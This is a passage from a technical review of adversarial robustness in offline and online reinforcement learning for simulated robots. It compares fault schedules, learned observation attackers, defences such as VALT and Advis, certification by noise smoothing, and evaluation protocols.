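Too many faults can make a policy forget how to walk normally, so Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto also tried varying $q$ during training. A linear schedule raises it at a constant rate. An adaptive schedule raises it when the policy improves and lowers it when the policy gets worse:

$$q\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(q+\eta(\bar R_n-\bar R_{n-1}),\,0,\,1\big),\qquad \bar R_n=\beta R_n+(1-\beta)\bar R_{n-1}.$$

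$R_n$ is the average score in the latest evaluation, which includes faults at rate $q$. With $\beta=0.9$, the latest evaluation has nine tenths of the weight, so there is little smoothing. The step size $\eta$ is 1.0 for Hopper, 0.7 for HalfCheetah and 0.3 for Ant.

Because the intermediate scores cancel when the updates are summed, $q$ equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the total change in the smoothed score, unless $q$ reaches 0 or 1. With scores expressed as fractions and $\eta=1$, a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 0.5 to $q$, and a fall back to 0.3 removes it. The schedule therefore makes training less adversarial whenever the smoothed score falls.

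Each cell below gives the clean score and then the score under adversarial faults.

| Robot | Fixed, 1M steps | Linear, 1M | Linear, 2M | Linear, 3M | Adaptive, 1M | Adaptive, 2M | Adaptive, 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 84.3 / 83.5 | 95.1 / 30.7 | 86.8 / 85.2 | 76.5 / 79.1 | 100.2 / 87.9 | 75.0 / 88.2 | 97.5 / 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 89.7 / 55.3 | 91.7 / 58.7 | 91.9 / 72.4 | 88.7 / 76.4 | 89.0 / 63.4 | 93.8 / 69.2 | 93.0 / 75.1 |
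| Ant | 130.0 / 91.6 | 125.0 / 84.6 | 130.5 / 104.2 | 123.7 / 117.7 | 124.8 / 98.2 | 131.0 / 115.7 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

After 3 million steps, the two schedules are about equally robust, but the adaptive one's clean score is higher by 21 points on Hopper, 4 on HalfCheetah and 7 on Ant. The paper takes this as evidence that the adaptive schedule avoids the trade-off between robustness and clean performance, but the Hopper result is too unstable to support that. Under the adaptive schedule, the Hopper clean score drops from 100.2 to 75.0 and then rises to 97.5, and at 2 million steps the linear schedule is ahead. Averaged over the three checkpoints, the adaptive schedule leads by 5 points on Hopper, 1 on HalfCheetah and 2 on Ant.

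Its advantage over a fixed $q$ is also uncertain. At 1 million steps it is 4 to 8 points better under adversarial faults, but its clean score is lower on HalfCheetah and Ant. The policy with a fixed $q$ was never trained for 3 million steps, so the gains at that point may come from longer training.

The theory behind the schedule does not guarantee that clean performance is maintained either. It assumes that training at a given $q$ improves the expected return, and that the return changes by at most $L$ per unit of $q$. The expected return then does not fall if the change in $q$ is no larger than the improvement divided by $L$, which nobody has measured. But this applies only to the return at the current fault rate, so a policy could satisfy the condition and still lose return on a healthy robot.

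The results also depended on the robot with a different pair of algorithms. With IQL for pretraining and 3 million steps of SAC with the adaptive schedule for fine-tuning, the score under adversarial faults rose from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant and from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper. Ant's clean score also rose, but Hopper's fell from 107.6 to 73.6, which the paper describes as a slight decrease.

### What holds for false observations

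A false observation does not create the conflict with conservatism, because the logged action remains a valid target and can satisfy both the imitation term and a smoothness penalty.

The theory in *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the two kinds of perturbation. *RobustVLA* fine-tunes robot policies online under noise in both observations and actions. Its bound on lost return under observation noise contains the noise level multiplied by the policy's sensitivity to its input, and a penalty can reduce that sensitivity. The bound for action noise contains the noise level and the amount the policy changes between updates, but not the sensitivity. However, the action noise is random at every step, so the policy has no constant fault to learn.

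The need for new experience returns once a false observation has caused a bad action, because the penalty has no information about which action would bring the robot back. A small example shows why this matters. Let $x$ be a robot's lean away from its normal posture, which grows by 10% per step if nothing corrects it. The policy corrects by $k$ times the lean it observes, and an attacker adds a constant error $n$:

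$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t-k\,(x_t+n).$$

For $k$ between 0.1 and 1.1, the lean settles $kn/(k-0.1)$ from normal. With $k=0.5$ that is $1.25n$. A smoothness penalty that lowered $k$ to 0.2 would cut the immediate error in the action by 60% but increase the final lean to $2n$. At $k=0.1$ the robot no longer recovers. The best $k$ depends on how the robot responds when it leans, and a log of only upright walking contains no data on that.

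Evidence from real robots supports practising recovery, though it does not cover adversarial attacks. In *FlowDPG*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained two robot arms to put earphones into their case, first offline and then online. Fine-tuning improved the robot's recovery from human disturbances. Ordinary success barely changed, rising from 88% to 92%, or one more success in 25 trials.

*Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) combines smoothing with fine-tuning. It uses an ensemble and a smoothness term much like RORL's, then continues training online. For observation attacks, the natural counterpart of adversarial fine-tuning would be to feed the actor false observations in a simulator and record the true states that follow. The critic could then learn from accurate outcomes in the states that attacks lead to. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto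 leave combining adversarial fine-tuning with observation defences to future work.

### The price of going online

Fine-tuning gives up the main benefit of offline learning, which is that the policy needs no further interaction before use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that starts collecting new data has to meet the safety requirements of any online control system. Adversarial fine-tuning makes those requirements harder to meet, because it runs the robot with the faults most likely to make it fall.

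Performance also tends to drop before it improves. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a Hopper policy fine-tuned with IQL got much worse at first, and finished above its starting level only when fine-tuning ran for 1 million steps. Recovery was much faster in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the median time to return to the starting level was 12,000 steps and all 24 runs did so within 38,000. The paper still recommends safeguards such as keeping the offline policy as a fallback.

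The paper measures sample efficiency by the million steps of fine-tuning alone and leaves out the search for faults. With the 2024 study's settings, the search for Ant would take 360,000 episodes (120 candidates over 30 generations, at 100 episodes each), or up to 360 million steps. In a simulator this takes only computing time, about 21 hours for Ant in the experiments of Otomo and colleagues. It would be infeasible on a physical robot, so the method needs a simulator accurate enough for the learned gait to work on the real machine. Someone who has such a simulator has less reason to train offline, except to save training time.

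## Stronger tests: learned attackers, certificates and comparable protocols

The attacks in the KAIST, RORL and DMBP studies choose each false observation separately, by its effect on the policy's next action. An attacker that plans ahead can do more damage. Researchers in online reinforcement learning have used reinforcement learning to train such attackers since 2021. One of these attackers cut the return of a Walker2d policy trained for smoothness by more than 90%, while the Actor Attack had cut it by less than 1%. None of the three offline studies tested its policies against a learned attacker, and their protocols differ too much for their scores to be ranked together.

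### Planning several steps ahead

For example, a robot might be on a raised path. While it is in the middle, one false observation makes it stumble and lose 2 points. A different one makes it step towards the edge, and it loses only 1 point if it then sees accurately and steps back. At the edge, a further false observation can make it step off, which loses 100 points and ends the episode.

The Critic Attack always chooses the stumble because it rates each action as if every later observation will be accurate. Over a 20-step episode, the robot loses 40 points and never goes near the edge. An attacker that plans ahead causes a smaller loss than the stumble on the first step to set up a much larger one on the second, and the robot loses 101 points in total.

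*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a Q-function that measures the effect of one perturbation from one that also includes future perturbations. The second kind gives a stronger attack, but an attacker who steals a critic may not know which kind it is.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, the planning attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker sees the true state $s$, and its action is the false observation $\tilde s\in B(s,\epsilon)$. The victim becomes part of the environment:

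$$\bar P(s'|s,\tilde s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\tilde s)\,P(s'|s,a),\qquad \bar r(s,\tilde s)=-\sum_a\pi(a|\tilde s)\,r(s,a).$$

The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the best policy in this process is the most damaging attack possible. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for this policy but may not find it.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the direct version, SA-RL, in 2021. Its attacker network takes in the true state and outputs the false observation. This output is 17 numbers per step on Walker2d and 111 on Ant, which makes learning slow.

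PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues published in 2022, needs a much smaller output. Its attacker network chooses only a target action $\hat a$ for the victim, which means 6 numbers on Walker2d and 8 on Ant. A gradient search then looks for the allowed observation that brings the victim closest to that action. For a deterministic actor like TD3+BC's, it solves

$$\tilde s=\arg\min_{\bar s\in B(s,\epsilon)}\|\pi(\bar s)-\hat a\|_2^2.$$

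The reduction is largest with images. For a game frame of 84 by 84 pixels, SA-RL would have to output 7,056 numbers, while PA-AD still outputs one action. But unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs gradients through the victim's policy.

Both groups also used their attackers for training. In alternating training, or ATLA, the agent and the attacker take turns learning, and each stays fixed while the other learns. This roughly doubles the number of simulator steps.

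### Learned attackers against smoothness penalties

Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that their earlier smoothness-trained policies were not robust enough against learned attackers. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, a later paper from Nakanishi's group, gives a detailed comparison. The table shows returns for PPO trained online with the SA-Reg penalty, using the agent from the median seed and 20 episodes per attack. The algorithm that trained the attacker is in brackets.

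| Robot | Clean | Actor Attack | Robust Critic Attack | SA-RL (PPO) | SA-RL (SAC) | PA-AD (PPO) | PA-AD (SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5613 | 4886 | 3313 | 2839 | 3715 | 3734 | 3408 |
| Hopper | 3617 | 3236 | 3514 | 1528 | 3686 | 2188 | 3278 |
| Walker2d | 4323 | 4305 | 4097 | 4101 | 293 | 3967 | 281 |
| Ant | 5543 | 5333 | 4249 | 3196 | 4965 | 3273 | 3301 |

The Walker2d policy looks almost immune to the Actor Attack, the Robust Critic Attack and two learned attackers trained with PPO. When the same two learned attackers are trained with SAC, the policy scores less than 300 points. The standard deviation under PA-AD is 898, which would fit nineteen early falls and one nearly complete episode. On Hopper, only the PPO-trained attackers do serious damage. A learned attack may therefore fail because the attacker was poorly trained, just as a gradient attack may fail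 because its search stopped too soon.

The penalty still raised the lowest return under the same attacks on every robot except Walker2d, by more than 2,900 points on HalfCheetah and more than 3,600 on Ant. Plain PPO's lowest returns were −128 on HalfCheetah, 871 on Hopper, 540 on Walker2d and −404 on Ant.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of training settings against each of six defences. The strongest 5% of combinations overlapped little between defences. An evaluator who reuses settings tuned against one defence to test another may therefore overestimate the second defence's robustness.

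Averages over attackers can also be misleading. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the highest mean and median return across the 432 attacks failed completely against some of them. Andam and colleagues suggest averaging over only the strongest few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, their method beats SA-Reg when that share is 2% or less, but SA-Reg does better when the share is larger. A random set of 30 attackers has about a 55% chance of including none of the strongest 2%.

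Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Running 2,328 learned attackers against each of six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot, or 36 minutes per attacker. A random search may be enough for many purposes. In a test with Robust Critic Attacks, random samples of up to 56 settings came close to the strongest attack from the full grid but never beat it.

### Using the agent's own critic as the attacker

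Alternating training has been hard to combine with off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which learn from stored data. The attacker needs trajectories from the current agent, but the agent keeps changing, so old trajectories soon stop being useful. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* proposes VALT (virtual alternative training), which removes the need for a second agent.

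It relies on a symmetry. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so the attacker's value function is the negative of the agent's value under attack. One critic can serve both, provided that its training target already assumes an attack at the next step. VALT also softens the worst case by making the attacker pay for departing from a uniform distribution $p$ over the allowed observations. In one version, the value of the next state becomes

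$$V_{\text{soft}}(s')=-\alpha\log\mathbb E_{\tilde s\sim p}\Big[\exp\big(-V(s',\tilde s)/\alpha\big)\Big],$$

where $V(s',\tilde s)$ is the value of acting in $s'$ on the false observation $\tilde s$. Suppose two false observations are equally likely under $p$ and lead to values of 10 and 4. At $\alpha=10$ the formula gives 6.56, near the average of 7. At $\alpha=1$ it gives 4.69, near the worst case. VALT-SOFT uses this formula with a network that approximates the attacker's distribution. VALT-EPS mixes uniform noise with the worst observation from a gradient search.

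Each cell below gives the clean return, then the lowest return under eight attacks, four of them learned.

| Robot | SAC | SAC + smoothness penalty | SAC with a separate attacker | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10985 / −51 | 6350 / 2026 | 7487 / 1823 | 6027 / 4647 | 5881 / 3584 |
| Hopper | 3199 / 2979 | 3237 / 2947 | 3359 / 3198 | 3297 / 3212 | 3228 / 2986 |
| Walker2d | 5866 / 337 | 5840 / 5180 | 3493 / 1343 | 5901 / 3442 | 5604 / 4981 |
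| Ant | 6583 / −1953 | 6790 / 68 | 6351 / −354 | 6332 / 1487 | 6719 / 2757 |

VALT clearly helps on HalfCheetah and Ant, where planning seems to matter most. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone gives the best worst-case result. Hopper is a weak test of the defences because even plain SAC loses only 7% of its return there. On HalfCheetah, VALT lowers the clean return by 45%, about as much as the smoothness penalty alone (42%). VALT needed between 0.5 and 3 million simulator steps, while SAC with a separate attacker needed 5.5 to 13 million.

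Many of the lowest returns for the SAC agents come from the plain Critic Attack, especially for agents that train under attack, because their critics already account for later perturbations and guide the attacker better. An evaluator could therefore strengthen the Robust Critic Attack on offline policies by recording its 10,000 transitions while an attack is running. This would give a Q-function closer to the one a planning attacker needs.

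### Estimating attacked returns from ordinary trajectories

Andam and colleagues avoid both a second agent and a second critic. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from trajectories that PPO has already collected without one. It uses importance sampling, which reweights each trajectory by how much more or less likely it would be under a different policy:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k|s_k)}.$$

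Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is RADIAL's worst-case policy. Because the ratios multiply, the weight reflects perturbations over many steps, but it can also shrink towards zero. If an attack can lower the probability of each good action from 0.5 to 0.4, every ratio is 0.8, and the weight is 0.11 after ten steps and $2\times10^{-10}$ after a hundred. Advis therefore uses short stretches of trajectory and raises $\epsilon$ gradually during training.

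The estimate remains approximate even with unlimited data because each action gets its own worst perturbation. The probabilities in $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ therefore need not add up to one, and no single attacker could produce them all.

Against the full set of 2,328 attackers, Advis had worst-case returns of 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d, about 320, 440 and 1,750 points higher than SA-Reg's. Its clean returns were 2%, 27% and 25% lower than SA-Reg's. Advis had the highest worst-case return of the six methods on all three robots, but this comparison tested each method without adding SA-Reg. The same researchers' RaC methods were tested against the same number of attackers, and the best of them beat Advis by about 690 points on HalfCheetah and 2,490 on Walker2d.

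### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An attack can also be too strong to learn from. If every observation on a narrow bridge is false, no policy can cross, and an agent training under that attack gets no useful signal. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the attacker by the return that remains possible. Their condition on an attack $\xi$ is

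$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^{*}_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

Each $Q^*$ is the value for a policy that has adapted to the conditions. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, $\alpha=0.6$ requires the attack to leave a value of at least 68 achievable. The attack must therefore be weak on the bridge but can be stronger on open ground.

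The practical algorithm chooses the direction and size of a perturbation separately. It gets the direction from a gradient through the critic and actor. A second critic, which takes the size as an extra input, estimates the return for 40 candidate sizes, and the attacker aims for the largest one that satisfies the condition. Because the optimal adapted policies are unavailable, the algorithm uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead.

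Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a SAC agent on HalfCheetah for 30 million steps with three seeds. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly near that size. Training with random sizes covered a wider range, but returns were lower than with $\alpha=0.6$, with or without an attack. The main tests used the same kind of one-step gradient attack as training, so they do not show how the agents would perform against a planning attacker.

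### What a fixed dataset allows

A learned attacker can test an offline policy as easily as an online one, since the evaluation already uses a simulator. But training the attacker and the policy in alternation requires new trajectories, because the log does not contain the outcomes of the changed actions.

VALT's critic target needs only logged transitions, the current networks and a search around each next state. VALT is probably the easiest of these methods to move offline, but its target, like WocaR-RL's, would often rely on actions missing from the log. RORL's penalty on disagreement between critics might limit the resulting errors. However, an online attempt to combine WocaR-RL's similar worst-case target with SAC did not work consistently across the four robots.

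Importance sampling is often used to evaluate one policy with data from another, but Advis benefits from using data the agent has just collected. In PPO, the ratio of the current policy's action probabilities to those of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stays near 1. A D4RL log may come from a very different policy whose action probabilities the learner has to estimate, and TD3+BC's actor is deterministic, so it has no action probabilities for the numerator.

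The reward-preserving method needs new returns collected under attacks of many sizes. A simpler version could still work offline by shrinking the perturbation budget at logged states where the critic predicts a large loss, so that the smoothness penalty does not suppress reactions the robot needs. The critic would have to be accurate near falls, where offline data is often scarce.

### Attacking the whole controller

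An attacker acts on everything between the sensor and the motors, so a fair test has to cover all of it, including DMBP's denoiser with its memory and BCQ's critic. If a defence adds random noise, a gradient attack should average the gradient over many draws of that noise, because the gradient from a single draw may point in a poor direction.

When a controller has memory, the true state alone no longer determines how it will respond to the next observation, so the attacker's state has to include that memory. For DMBP on Walker2d, the attacker's state would contain 91 numbers, with 17 for the true state, 6 for the last action and 68 for the four stored estimates. SA-RL could then learn slow, steady offsets that exploit the memory, without needing gradients through the denoiser.

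A defence can also make the victim's critic unreliable for finding attacks, so the test should include attackers that train their own critics after the defence is in place.

### Certificates from random noise

Even 2,328 failed attacks do not prove that no attack can succeed. A certificate does, within stated limits. The most general method, policy smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy acts. The attacker's budget $\tau$ covers the whole episode:

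$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le\tau,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$. The attacker may spend it evenly or save it for one critical moment. If the noisy policy reaches a return of at least $C$ with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\tau/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p=0.9$, the guaranteed probability is 0.61 at $\tau=\sigma$ and 0.24 at $\tau=2\sigma$.

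Kumar and colleagues proved this in 2021, and Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) outline the argument in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. An attacker who randomises cannot beat the best deterministic one. The smoothing noise has the same spread in every direction and at every step, so the proof can replace any deterministic attacker with one who uses the whole budget on a single coordinate at the first step. The proof then compares two normal distributions with means $\tau$ apart. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on distinguishing two distributions, identifies the event that loses the most probability under this shift, and the formula above gives the probability it has left.

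To bound the average return, the evaluator runs the noisy policy many times, applies the formula at each observed return and adds up the results. The number of runs limits the guarantee. Even if all 10,000 runs return 200, the standard bound at 95% confidence still allows for up to about 1.4% of returns being lower. The certified average is therefore 177 at $\tau=\sigma$, 117 at $\tau=2\sigma$ and 43 at $\tau=3\sigma$.

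*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains policies specifically for this kind of certificate. Its method, CAMP, widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, so that noise changes the chosen action less often. A second network learns normally and keeps the first from inflating its values. On a pole-balancing task with five frames per observation and $\sigma=0.4$, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0, compared with training on noisy observations alone. Training took 0.93 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 0.42 hours for the simpler method.

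The guarantee requires the controller to always run with the noise. Wang and colleagues describe a noisy agent's certified return as significantly lower than the same agent's ordinary return without noise. More noise gives a guarantee against larger attacks but hides more of the true state.

CAMP works only for policies that choose from a short list of actions, since continuous torques have no second-best action. The certificate depends only on the returns of the noisy policy, so an evaluator could compute one for TD3+BC. But it would guarantee little against attacks like those in the offline studies. A change of 0.05 in all 17 coordinates for 1,000 steps has a total size of 6.5. Even to keep $\tau$ at $2\sigma$, the controller would have to add noise to every feature with a standard deviation more than three times the feature's own, which would leave little usable information in the observation.

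The same calculation explains part of the gap between certificates and attack results. Agents in the CAMP study did better under actual attacks than their certificates guaranteed, partly because these attacks started using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the moments when it would do most harm.

### Why the offline scores do not form a ranking

The three offline studies differ at almost every point of the protocol. The KAIST column describes the tests on TD3+BC.

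| | KAIST defences | RORL | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL version | v0, judging by the scores | v2 | v2, judging by the scores |
| Datasets in the main attack tests | medium-replay, medium-expert, expert | medium | medium-replay, expert |
| Observations | probably normalised | normalised | raw |
| ε | 0.05 | 0 to 0.3, averaged | 0.05 to 0.15, by robot and dataset |
| Search at each step | 5 gradient steps | 50 samples, or 10 gradient steps from each of 20 starts | 20 samples |
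| Attacker's access | actor and critic, or actor and 10,000 transitions | actor and critic | policy, critic and denoiser |
| Policies per result | 5 seeds | 4 seeds | 5 checkpoints |
| Choice of λ and other settings | five weights tried, with no selection rule given | separate settings for many datasets | no penalty; settings vary with robot and noise |

The main attack tests of the KAIST defences and RORL have no dataset in common. The KAIST and DMBP studies share two dataset types, but apparently in different versions. The DMBP study seems to have used v2, because TD3+BC's clean average there was 87.7, and Fujimoto and Gu's scores for the same six datasets average 83.7 on v2 and 70.6 on v0.

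Using the same $\epsilon$ would not make the attacks equal either, because DMBP's applies to raw observations. For example, a raw change of 0.1 is half a standard deviation for a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.2, but only a thirtieth for a joint velocity with a standard deviation of 3.

Averaging over budgets also hides other differences between policies. A policy that scores 90 up to $\epsilon=0.15$ and 0 beyond it has the same average over budgets from 0 to 0.3 as a policy that scores 45 throughout, but the first is much better if sensor errors never exceed 0.1.

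A common test should fix the dataset version and the observation scale. Researchers should publish each feature's standard deviation so that others can convert $\epsilon$ into physical units. They should also report the score at each budget, including zero, and compare defended and undefended policies that share a seed. Developers of a defence should choose $\lambda$ on some tasks, keep it unchanged on others, and tune the baseline with an equal search.

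Every policy should also be tested against the same minimum set of attacks. Gradient searches should use several random starts and enough steps that adding more no longer lowers the score. The tests should also include attacks that use several newly trained critics, and learned attackers of both designs, trained with more than one algorithm. The main result should be each policy's return under the attack that lowers it most, measured again on new episodes because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low.

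This is practical for policies of the usual size. Three robots, three datasets and five seeds make 45 policies. Testing one defence with 50 learned attackers per policy, at 36 minutes per attacker, would take about 1,350 processor-hours, or roughly a day on 56 processor cores.
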